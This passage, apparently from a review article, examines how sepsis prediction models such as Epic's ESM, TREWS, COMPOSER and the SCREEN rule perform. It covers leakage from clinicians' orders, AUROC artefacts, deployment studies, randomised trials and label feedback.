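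Performance also depended on which order marked the cut-off. The AUROC was 0.53 before the first blood culture and 0.61 before the first order for fluids. The second figure was hardly lower than the AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria, but the fluid cut-off was a weak test because it removed very few scores. Fewer than a third of septic patients had an order for fluids, and the median order came four minutes after the criteria were met.

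Kamran and colleagues suggest that cultures made the largest difference because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, who led the research, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's data probably encodes clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally". Epic responded by pointing Becker's Hospital Review to studies in which hospitals using the model reported lower mortality and faster antibiotics. Those studies concern what happens when staff receive alerts, and a score could be a useful reminder even if it never flagged a patient before clinicians suspected sepsis.

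### What a model without orders lost

The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 does not by itself show that version 1 relied on clinicians' orders, because the model also had less data at the earlier time. At the time of the first order, a typical septic patient's record contained 22 laboratory and medication orders, compared with 79 when the patient met the criteria. The patient may also have been less ill at the time of the first order.

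To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a baseline model that excluded orders and used only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and information from past visits. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before the first order, compared with a drop of 0.15 for the ESM. If the baseline is a fair guide, about three-fifths of the ESM's decline came from having earlier and sparser data, and at most the remaining 0.06 came from losing access to orders.

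The comparison still supports their interpretation. The ESM did better than the baseline by 0.02 before patients met the sepsis criteria, but worse by 0.04 before clinicians placed the first order. Its additional inputs helped only once clinicians had started to act. The baseline also partly reflects clinicians' judgement, because worried nurses take vital signs more often, so the 0.06 change could understate how much both models depended on staff.

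Kamran and colleagues also divided the septic stays into five groups by the number of orders on record when treatment began. In every group, the ESM did worse before the first order, although the gap narrowed as the number of orders grew. They conclude that the loss of data and the reliance on treatment both contributed to the gap, a more modest claim than readers might infer from the headline figure of 0.47.

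The recognition proxy can also be too early or too late. Among septic patients who received antibiotics, a quarter had them ordered more than 11 hours before meeting the criteria. Some of those antibiotics may have been for another purpose, such as preventing infection after surgery, in which case the analysis discarded hours when nobody suspected sepsis. In other cases, a doctor may have suspected sepsis for some time before ordering anything, and the analysis would wrongly count the model's scores from that period as earlier than recognition.

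### The highest-score artefact

Using each stay's highest score creates another problem. The model produces more scores during a longer stay, so at least one is more likely to be high. If septic and non-septic patients are observed for different lengths of time, their highest scores will tend to differ even if the scores carry no information about sepsis.

Suppose every score is an independent random number. A septic patient has n scores and a patient without sepsis has m. Each of the n + m scores is equally likely to be the highest, and n of them belong to the septic patient, so

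P(septic patient has the higher maximum) = n / (n + m)

This probability is the AUROC for that pair. It equals 0.5 only if both patients have the same number of scores.

In the Michigan data, septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while stays without sepsis lasted a median of 86 hours. Kamran and colleagues report order times only for septic stays, so they presumably scored the other stays up to discharge. With a score every 20 minutes, the median septic stay would have 15 scores (n) before the criteria were met, and the median stay without sepsis would have 258 (m). Random numbers would then have an AUROC of 15/273, or 0.05. When all scores up to discharge count, septic stays have more scores than the others because they lasted a median of 268 hours, and random numbers would have an AUROC of 0.76.

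Real scores are far from independent. Age and chronic illness barely change during a stay, and a patient with a high score at noon will probably still have one at 12:20. If scores never changed, the number of repetitions would not matter and an uninformative model would have an AUROC of 0.5. But the artefact can be large even when scores change rarely. If a useless model drew a new random score only once every 24 hours, the typical septic patient would have one score before meeting the criteria and the typical patient without sepsis would have four, giving an AUROC of 0.20. With all scores up to discharge included, the AUROC would be 12/16, or 0.75.

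An AUROC of 0.47 in this design therefore does not necessarily mean that the model was no better than chance, since the long observation of healthy patients may have concealed some real information in its scores. By the same reasoning, the 0.87 is partly due to the long stays of septic patients. The drop from 0.62 to 0.47 is harder to explain in this way, because the typical septic patient lost only about an hour of scores, although some lost many more. The comparison with the baseline model is also more reliable than the absolute figures, because the same imbalance affected both models. Length of stay could still distort that comparison, since a model whose score jumps with each new order would give long-stay patients more opportunities for a high maximum.

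How useful version 1 is in practice depends less on this argument. A ward has to deal with every alert during an 86-hour stay, so a PPV of 5% is a fair description of its workload. The model also flagged only one in five septic patients before the first order.

Studies of timing support the same conclusion, and they avoid the artefact because they include only septic patients. In one US health system, version 1 scores reached an alert threshold of 5 at a median of seven hours after the first lactate sample. In another study, described by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score crossed thresholds of 8 to 10. The scores could have risen late because patients got worse after the first order, rather than because the model uses orders as inputs, but either way they rose after clinicians had begun to act.

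The artefact can also make a model look better than it is. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the ESM on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, without showing the scores to staff. It used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for septic patients and the highest score of the stay for everyone else, which gave an AUROC of 0.86.

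Among these patients, hospital stays without sepsis lasted a median of 4.7 hours, long enough for about 19 scores at one every 15 minutes. A septic patient with a full eight-hour window had 32. If all the scores were random and independent, the septic patient would have the higher maximum with probability 32/51, giving an AUROC of 0.63. Tuttle and colleagues warn that short stays among patients without sepsis inflate the result, the opposite of what happened at Michigan.

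They then repeated the evaluation hourly. Starting two hours after admission, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight, so every patient had a window of the same length. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for each correct one from about 6 to 24.

The artefact accounts for only part of the difference between 0.86 and 0.62. By the second hour, some patients with minor complaints have gone home and some septic patients have already met the definition, so the patients who remain are harder to rank. The hourly method also gives the model no credit for assigning higher risk soon after arrival, when sepsis is more common.

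Other prediction-level results for version 2 are much higher. Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, and Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four. Both groups had adapted the model to their own hospitals' data, while Tuttle and colleagues used the general version. Prediction-level scoring removes one source of bias, but the result still depends on the time window, the patients and the version of the model.

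### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 in 2022. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that it had adopted Sepsis-3, which did not exist when Epic developed the first model (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). The health news site STAT obtained corporate documents showing that Epic had also reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and now recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it (*Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*).

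The new model is a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by those before it. This lets the effect of one input depend on another, so a fast pulse can count for more in a patient with low blood pressure. The model's 66 inputs still include some records of care, among which Dutta and colleagues list medication administration and procedures.

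Wong and colleagues published the largest test of version 2 in February 2026. It covers 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. Singh was an author of this study and of the two that found that version 1 performed poorly. After the main analysis, the researchers moved the cut-off for septic patients earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a body-fluid culture.

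| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before Sepsis-3 criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before the first order | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV at 60% sensitivity | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before the first order, flagged patients | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

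Moving the cut-off earlier lowered version 2's performance by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas version 1's fell to 0.47. This is the strongest evidence that the new model's predictions reflect more than clinicians' orders. The highest-score artefact makes the evidence more convincing, because an earlier cut-off leaves septic patients with fewer scores while other patients keep all of theirs, which tends to lower measured performance.

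However, the figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, because Kamran and colleagues studied people admitted to hospital, while Wong and colleagues also included emergency visits. At Emory and MetroHealth, the median encounter without sepsis lasted about five hours. Many of these patients are easy to distinguish from those who will develop sepsis, and their short visits give the model few chances to produce a high score. The formula above gives random scores an AUROC of very roughly 0.2 to 0.5 across the four systems, compared with 0.05 in the older Michigan data.

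Version 1 also looked better on these encounters, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84, so comparing the two versions on the same patients is more informative than any comparison across papers. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold, and it remained better when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order. At 60% sensitivity, its PPV was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1.

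The comparison may have favored version 2 because it was producing live alerts while version 1 ran silently. If an alert prompts a nurse to request a lactate test, the high score comes before the order and counts as an early success. The alert may also lead to the culture and antibiotics that help classify the patient as a sepsis case.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated accuracy. They point out that the rate of sepsis stayed the same after the switch and that version 1 had already been producing alerts in the same workflow. This makes it less likely that the new alerts created many extra cases, but they could still have changed when clinicians placed orders.

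The exclusions also affect the reported sensitivity. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and left out patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this removed 30.1% of septic encounters. If these encounters counted as misses, the sensitivity of 60% would fall to about 42% there, and to 54% at Emory.

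Many of these patients were probably so obviously ill that staff didn't need software to notice. But the restriction affects early detection, because in the first hour the model gives a usable score only after someone has ordered a blood test and the laboratory has returned the result.

Staff would also have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next four hours. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silences further alerts for eight hours after each one. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV stayed low. Tuttle and colleagues found that a similar rule lowered their prediction-level AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis silence the alerts that would have come closer to onset.

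### A silent test, and the lactate order

Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem of live alerts by hiding the scores from staff. Their results before treatment, published in April 2026, look even better at first, because performance on Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the orders for blood cultures and intravenous antibiotics. They contrast this with the decline Kamran and colleagues found and conclude that version 2 showed no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition.

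For Sepsis-3, this result follows almost entirely from how they defined the label. They set time zero at the first culture or antibiotic, and the main analysis already excluded everything after time zero, so discarding scores from after the first culture or antibiotic could hardly change the result. The same problem applies to the ASE, because a culture or antibiotic can also set its time zero. SEP-1 provides a better test because its time zero depends on SIRS signs and organ dysfunction, and under that definition the AUROC decreased slightly.

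The lactate order can come before a Sepsis-3 time zero, so it also provides a real test. When Dutta and colleagues kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This drop is hard to reconcile with their conclusion, because they had listed the lactate order among the signs that clinicians had begun to act.

But the fall in AUROC does not prove that the model relies on lactate orders, because a change in the patients could also explain it. The area under the precision-recall curve rose at the same time, from 0.24 to 0.38, which would be odd if the model had only lost its most useful information. If the filter left mainly patients with a lactate order, the comparison would contain fewer healthy patients, who are easy to rank, and a larger share with sepsis. That would lower the AUROC and raise precision.

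Results were similar among patients admitted from the emergency department, 10% of whom had sepsis. The AUROC was also 0.75, and the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.26, slightly higher than for all encounters. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off only for septic patients and found that version 2's performance fell by no more than 0.02 when they used the lactate order as the cut-off. Their analysis does not suggest that version 2 depends heavily on the order, so a change in the mix of patients seems more likely to explain most of the fall in Boston.

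The AUROC of 0.75 for admitted patients may be the most useful figure in either study for judging what version 2 adds. It excludes emergency visits that ended without admission and, because of how Dutta and colleagues set time zero, uses only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic. Version 1's nearest equivalent is the 0.53 that Kamran and colleagues measured before blood cultures. The two studies used different hospitals and labels, so the difference of 0.22 does not measure the improvement. Septic patients admitted from the emergency department reached time zero a median of 2.9 hours after arrival, so the model had few scores for each of them. An AUROC of 0.75 from so few scores is hard to explain unless the model has some real ability to rank patients before treatment starts.

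Several changes could explain the improvement. Version 2 has a more flexible structure, local training, a clinical label in place of billing codes and less reliance on antibiotics. No study has tested these changes separately, so nobody can say which mattered most. This time, Wong and colleagues' results also agreed with the developer's own figures. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2, within the range they found. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

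### Patients who never receive a culture or treatment

Counting only the scores recorded before clinicians recognized sepsis does not change how cases are labeled. All three 2026 studies of version 2 used a Sepsis-3 label, which requires a culture and antibiotics, so every positive case was one that clinicians eventually suspected. Studies using this label can show that a score rose before clinicians acted, but not that the model would have found a patient for whom they never acted.

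A model can do well even before the first order by predicting which patients doctors will suspect have sepsis, because patients who arrive with a fever are more likely both to have sepsis and to have a culture ordered three hours later. Discarding every score that follows the order therefore does not show whether the model is predicting sepsis or doctors' suspicion of it.

The label in the 2024 study was slightly less restrictive, because a patient could qualify through SIRS signs and organ dysfunction. As a result, 228 of the 3,766 stays labeled as sepsis had no recorded order for antibiotics, fluids, cultures or lactate as part of sepsis treatment. Clinicians might have missed sepsis in these patients, or some may never have had it, since the same signs can occur without an infection. A label that does not require clinicians to suspect infection needs some other evidence of infection.

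Michigan's figures for version 2 show how little a group of untreated patients with sepsis would affect the results. At 60% sensitivity, the model correctly flagged about 800 septic patients and flagged about 5,300 others whom the study counted as false alarms. Suppose 50 of those 5,300 had sepsis that nobody cultured or treated. Those would be the model's most valuable alerts, but the study would count them as errors. Relabelling them correctly would raise the PPV only from 13% to 14%. A model that instead flagged 50 patients without sepsis would have had the same PPV, sensitivity and specificity in the study.

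## Deployment studies and trials: whether alerts change care

An alert can help a patient even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. A doctor who suspects it at 10:00 may then be busy with another patient, and an alert at 11:00 could prompt the doctor to start antibiotics sooner. Accuracy studies cannot measure this benefit, so researchers have to compare patients whose staff saw alerts with patients whose staff did not.

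Death is a good outcome measure because it does not depend on any rule about cultures or SOFA points. Researchers can count deaths and record the hour of the first antibiotic correctly even when they disagree about who had sepsis. But the sepsis label still matters if it determines whose deaths they count. Suppose 100 of a hospital's patients meet the label each month, and 15 of them die. The hospital switches on an alert, and staff respond by culturing and treating 20 more patients, all mildly ill, who would have recovered anyway. Now 120 patients meet the label and 15 die. Mortality among patients who meet the label has fallen from 15% to 12.5%, although the alert has prevented no deaths.

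Counting deaths among all 1,000 patients avoids this error but can miss a real benefit. If 3% of patients have sepsis and an alert cuts their mortality from 15% to 12%, overall hospital mortality falls by only 0.09 percentage points. If overall mortality starts at 2%, a trial would need about 370,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop, while a trial restricted to septic patients would need about 2,000 per group. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to select patients by the label.

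### Deployments without random assignment

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning model whose alerts clinicians open and then confirm or dismiss. In *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021) followed 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years and found that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study at one of the hospitals. At the request of clinicians there, the deployed version raised an alert only once the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction.

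Adams and colleagues published the main outcome study in 2022. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), the system monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered the 6,877 with sepsis whose alert came before their first antibiotic. After adjusting for how ill patients were, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours were nearly a fifth less likely to die than the others.

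All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared prompt confirmation with late or no confirmation. The most likely source of bias is that clinicians confirm clear cases faster. Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss alerts on septic patients with complex or atypical cases. These patients may well be more likely to die regardless of the response to the alert.

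A made-up example shows how large this bias could be. Half of a group of septic patients have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of death, while the other half have atypical symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the typical cases and 40% of the atypical ones, and confirmation has no effect on the risk of death. Mortality is then 13.3% among patients with a prompt confirmation and 17.5% among the rest, a relative difference of 24%. Adjusting for severity removes only the part of this difference that the record captures, so the part that only the doctor at the bedside could see remains.

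Henry and colleagues also found that use of the tool was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours earlier. This figure has the same weakness, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend to both confirm the alert and order antibiotics quickly. Two of the researchers and the university receive revenue from Bayesian Health, the company that licenses the technology. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) calls the TREWS outcome study a "prospective multisite trial", although nobody assigned patients or hospitals to go without alerts.

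The University of California San Diego used a before-and-after comparison instead. In December 2022 it switched on COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates the risk of sepsis in the next four hours, in two emergency departments. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient with a high score, an alert appeared, and the nurse could reply that no infection was suspected, that treatment was already in progress, or that they would tell a doctor immediately. The system did not alert for patients who had already started the sepsis care bundle. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 septic patients from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after.

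Mortality among these patients was 10.3% before the launch and 9.5% after. Boussina and colleagues estimated the benefit at 1.9 percentage points rather than 0.8, because a statistical model fitted to the earlier months predicted that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%). The model accounted for season, age, other illnesses and COVID-19. More than half of the estimated benefit is therefore a predicted rise that did not happen. The model's estimate of normal winter mortality was based on less than two years of monthly data, collected during the pandemic.

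The sepsis label required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, both of which an alert could prompt. The number of septic patients the hospitals identified rose 11% after the launch, from about 7.2 a day to 7.9, while deaths among them stayed at roughly 0.75 a day. These figures could arise if the alerts had enlarged the group by a tenth by adding mildly ill patients and saved nobody, or if the winter had brought more septic patients and the alerts had saved some of them.

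Boussina and colleagues report that patients were about equally ill in both periods, with a median SOFA score of 2 and a median lactate of 2.4. This is some evidence against the less favourable explanation, but adding one mild case to every ten would hardly change either median. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

Boussina and colleagues suggest that the programme worked by speeding up treatment. Their evidence is that patients whose nurse chose to notify a doctor received antibiotics about 20 hours sooner, after adjustment, than patients whose alert got no reply. But patients whose nurse replied that treatment was already in progress also received them about 19 hours sooner. An alert could hardly have caused that second difference, so much of the first may also reflect which patients staff were already worried about. The share of patients who received the complete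 care bundle rose to 53.4%, compared with an expected 48.4%, which is better evidence that the programme changed care.

Two before-and-after studies of the ESM report even larger effects. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) found that the odds of sepsis-related death at a single centre in South Carolina fell by 44% after staff began using the score for screening. Here too, an influx of milder cases could explain some of the fall, but to explain all of it, the influx would have had to increase the number of survivors counted as septic by 79%, which seems too large an increase. Other changes at the hospital between the two periods could account for some of the rest. Cull and colleagues call their study "hypothesis generating", which seems right.

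The preprint *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) covers all 101,138 inpatient encounters at one health system instead of selecting patients by the label. Of these, 14,254 came from the four months after the ESM became visible to clinicians in August 2024. In those months, inpatient mortality was 1.21%, compared with the 1.82% predicted by models trained on the earlier period, and antibiotic use was 43.5%, compared with a predicted 47.0%.

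These results are hard to attribute to the alert. To explain them, a warning about one condition would have had to prevent a third of all deaths in the hospital. The earlier period included a whole winter, but the later one ended on 26 December, before the worst of the winter. Encounters also fell from about 195 a day to 111, which suggests that the two periods covered different mixes of patients. Deaths, long stays, antibiotic use and recorded sepsis all fell, as they would if the later patients were healthier.

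Pooling such studies does not remove their shared biases. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024), a meta-analysis, combined 18 studies and found that the risk of death was 19% lower with alerts. Average mortality across the studies was 14%, which is far too high for all emergency department patients, so the studies must mostly have counted deaths among patients someone had identified as seriously ill or septic.

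### Randomised trials

Random assignment controls for seasons, staffing and other changes that affect both groups. It avoids the label problem only if the researchers also choose which patients to analyse without using anything the alert could have influenced.

Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022) randomised emergency patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland to usual care or to care with a visible ESM flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. The analysis covered 285 patients with the alert and 313 without. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the usual-care group.

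The trial's combined measure of survival and length of stay showed a statistically significant difference. Hospital Healthcare reported that neither difference was significant by itself (p = 0.086 for deaths and 0.124 for length of stay), but MetroHealth's own account of the trial credited the system with better survival and shorter stays.

The trial ran in 2019, so it must have used version 1 of the ESM. At Michigan, that version's scores from before clinicians' first order ranked patients no better than chance. A model can apparently speed up treatment without being good at finding unsuspected cases. The message to the pharmacist may explain much of the speedup, since a pharmacist can prepare and follow up on a drug that a doctor has already decided to give.

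*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* tested automated pages meant to prompt treatment rather than detect sepsis. A computer monitored patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis and identified those at risk of not getting the recommended care within three hours. Staff received a page about 670 of these patients and no page about another 707. They ordered the full set of care for 29.6% of patients with a page and 21.1% of those without. Mortality was 8.4% with a page and 8.3% without. With groups of this size, the true effect could have been between about three percentage points lower mortality and three points higher, so the trial could not confirm or rule out a benefit like the one estimated for COMPOSER.

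A hospital in Thailand tested a learned model's alert in a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns groups of patients rather than individuals. The alert raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The median wait was already short, at 50 minutes, and fell to 46. The analysis included 256 septic patients in the alert group and 318 in the control group. If the alert affected who was diagnosed with sepsis, the two groups may not be fully comparable despite the randomisation.

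The largest trial, SCREEN, included everyone on the participating wards. Arabi and colleagues ran it at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia from October 2019 to July 2021 and published it in *JAMA*. The alert used no machine learning and appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure or an altered mental state. These signs make up the quick bedside score (qSOFA) that Seymour and colleagues derived in 2016.

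SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward begins without the intervention and starts it at a randomly assigned time. At first the computer calculated alerts on all 45 wards but showed them to nobody. About every two months, staff on another group of wards began to see them. NEJM Journal Watch notes that the researchers trained ward staff in how to respond and expected them to acknowledge and document each alert, so the trial tested this whole programme rather than the alerts alone.

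Of 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts, 3.2% died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of 30,613 patients on wards with hidden alerts. After adjustment for calendar period and differences between wards, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). *Sepsis screening decreases mortality*, published in the physician-run newsletter Sensible Medicine, criticised the *JAMA* article for not discussing whether its statistically significant result was also clinically significant, and for leaving the crude difference out of its one-sentence conclusion.

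A stepped-wedge trial needs adjustment for changes over time, because the visible alerts come later on average. Suppose ward mortality was 3.0% early on and the pandemic raised it to 3.6%. An alert that prevented 15% of deaths would lower it to 3.06%, and a crude comparison would show no benefit. Something like this may have happened in the trial, since 11.8% of patients in the visible-alert group had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. The adjusted result depends on how well the statistical model separated the alert's effect from the pandemic's. In its summary, Critical Care Reviews rates the trial's internal validity as only moderate for this reason.

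The trial also found possible harms. After adjustment, visible alerts were associated with more emergency calls for cardiac arrest, more new kidney dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment. New infections with multidrug-resistant bacteria were less common.

SCREEN provides the best evidence so far that sepsis alerts can reduce deaths, and its alert used a rule that requires only a watch and a blood-pressure cuff. So if outcomes improve after a hospital installs a learned model, the hospital can't assume that the learning caused the improvement. Staff training, a clear procedure and regular prompting might have achieved as much with the simpler rule.

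### What an alert adds to what staff would have done

The benefit of an alert depends on how much it changes the chance that someone acts. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, built a mathematical model of this and applied it to an alert system under consideration at NewYork-Presbyterian, a group of hospitals in New York. A physician assistant there watches over about 200 patients per shift but has time to check only some of them. The model's two main behavioural quantities are the chance that the assistant is prompted to check a patient without an alert, which Chan and colleagues set at 10%, and the increase that an alert brings, which they set at 50 percentage points. This gives flagged patients a 60% chance of a check.

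With these values, flagging ten septic patients leads to six checks instead of one. If staff would have checked five of the ten anyway, the same 60% rate would add only one check, even though the model's accuracy is the same in both cases. Version 1 of the ESM was closer to the second case at Michigan, where 660 of the 843 septic patients it flagged received antibiotics in time.

Alerts about patients who are already receiving attention can also do harm when time is short. Chan and colleagues illustrate limited capacity with 100 people whom an algorithm ranks perfectly. If 60% of flagged people and 10% of the others lead to a request for a check, flagging the top 40 produces 0.6 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 30 requests. If staff can manage 40 checks, the hospital should flag the top 60 to use the remaining ten. If staff can manage only ten, a patient who gains little may take the place of one who would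 gain a lot, so the hospital should flag only about the top 30.

Chan and colleagues tested this in a simulation with records from 85,160 encounters at eight hospitals. Fixed alert thresholds, chosen without regard to staff capacity, found up to 40% fewer septic patients than the best threshold. The model with the higher AUROC was not always the better choice, because AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including many that a busy ward would never use. Version 2 of the ESM had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.806 for a model they trained themselves, but their model found 13% more cases on average when the assistant could check only 10 to 30 of the 200 patients.

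The simulation's results follow from its assumptions and were not observed on a ward. The 10% and 60% came from a clinician at the hospital group, and the main analysis applies them to every patient. In practice, staff are much more likely to be checking a patient with a culture order than one without. If a model gives its highest scores to patients whom doctors already suspect of having sepsis, its alerts add the least for those patients. Chan and colleagues found that competition for checks becomes worse in this situation, when an alert's effect declines as predicted risk rises. The simulation also uses the ASE label to count successes, so it would leave out a septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated.

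### Alerts that produce their own labels

Once staff can see a model's alerts, the alerts influence the labels that the hospital will use to evaluate it. SCREEN offers unusually good evidence of this, because the computer applied the same rule on every ward and only the visibility of the alerts differed. These are the figures for patients who triggered one:

| Care after the alert | Alert hidden | Alert visible |
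|---|---|---|
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 10.3% | 14.2% |
| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 6.8% | 14.4% |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 49.9% | 60.3% |
| New antibiotics during the ward stay | 72.2% | 80.8% |

The last two rows show the actions that define suspected infection in the Sepsis-3 label. Both were more common when staff could see the alert, as expected, since the programme recommends them. The comparison is imperfect because the pandemic changed the mix of patients and a few staff on the hidden-alert wards saw alerts.

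Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have organ dysfunction, and a simplified sepsis label requires organ dysfunction and a culture. While the alerts are hidden, staff culture half of the flagged patients, whether or not they have organ dysfunction. This gives 200 positive labels and a PPV of 20%. When the alerts are visible, staff culture 60%, which gives 240 positive labels and a PPV of 24%. If another 200 patients meet the label without being flagged, sensitivity also rises, from 50% to 55%. Both measures improve although the model and the patients are unchanged. Because the extra cultures all come after the alert, the 40 new cases also count as early warnings.

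Some of those 40 may be real cases of sepsis that staff would otherwise have missed, in which case the alert corrected the label. Others may be patients whose organ dysfunction had another cause, and the two groups look the same in the record.

Retraining on these records passes the effect on to the next version of the model. Patients like those the old version flagged now have positive labels more often, so the new version will give them higher scores and prompt still more cultures. The old version prompted no cultures for the patients it overlooked, so those whom no clinician suspected of having sepsis keep their negative labels.

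Successful treatment has the opposite effect and lowers PPV, because an alert that helps to prevent organ failure counts as a false alarm. A hospital that retrained on such cases would teach the model to ignore patients like those it had helped most. Because the two effects can offset each other, a steady PPV doesn't prove that a model still works as well as it did at launch.

At San Diego, Boussina and colleagues checked COMPOSER's sensitivity and PPV every two weeks and planned to retrain it if either fell below a set level, which had not happened by the time they published. These checks would catch a broken data feed. But if they use the outcome study's sepsis label, which requires a culture and four days of antibiotics, extra treatment prompted by the alerts could hide a real decline in accuracy. A hospital could guard against this by hiding the alerts for a small random share of patients,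 as SCREEN did for whole wards, and calculating accuracy on those patients alone. It would have to judge whether withholding the alerts was ethical, though doing so is easier to justify while their benefit remains uncertain.

### The 2026 clearance of a continuous monitor

Regulators have begun to allow the sale of such systems. On 30 April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, which is made by the company that licenses the Johns Hopkins technology. The agency found the device "substantially equivalent" to devices already on the market. A company can obtain this type of clearance without a randomised trial, and the finding does not establish that the device reduces deaths.

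Healthcare Dive, citing the agency's summary, reported that the device analyses the patient's main complaint, laboratory results, vital signs, procedures and medications, and can put a flag such as "sepsis risk high" in the record. Procedures and medications are records of what staff have done, so the inputs include care-process signals. The FDA's database shows that it cleared the device without a predetermined change control plan, an advance agreement that lets a manufacturer make specified updates without applying again. Retraining that significantly changed the device's performance would therefore need a new submission, which at least slows the feedback between alerts and labels.

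Bayesian Health's announcement, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* (Health IT Outcomes, 2026), describes its product as the first cleared device to flag sepsis "before clinical suspicion" and states that septic patients are 18% less likely to die when clinicians act on the product's alerts in time. That figure comes from the 2022 TREWS study, which compared prompt responses with slower ones and so can't show how many patients would have died without the system.

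The claim about clinical suspicion depends on the reference standard, the method used to determine which test patients had sepsis. If that method requires a culture and antibiotics, as the label in the 2026 ESM studies did, even a good result can't show that the device finds patients whom clinicians would have missed altogether.

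## Independent labels: ways to test detection without relying on clinicians' orders

To test whether a model finds sepsis that clinicians miss, someone has to judge whether patients had sepsis when no clinician cultured or treated them. This judgment is an independent reference if it does not draw on the patient's later care, the outcome or the model's output. Ordinary hospital records do not contain such judgments, so researchers have to collect or estimate them.

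### Asking about every patient every day

Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction*, objected that developers were using the same measurements to define sepsis and to predict it. They instead took training labels from the daily questionnaire in the surgical intensive-care unit in Mannheim, which covered every patient whether or not anyone had ordered a culture. Lindner and colleagues later compared the questionnaire with computed labels.

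For each patient, a senior physician used a tablet to pick one of five diagnoses, ranging from neither SIRS nor sepsis to septic shock. The physician also recorded where any infection was, whether it was suspected or verified, which organs were failing, and whether infection was causing the failure, a judgement that no computed rule captures.

Questionnaires collected over one year covered 620 patients, 200 of whom developed sepsis on their second day in the unit or later. The researchers left out anyone whose sepsis began sooner, because there would have been no earlier measurements to learn from. The day-by-day agreement between the physicians' labels and a computed Sepsis-3 label had a kappa of only 0.34.

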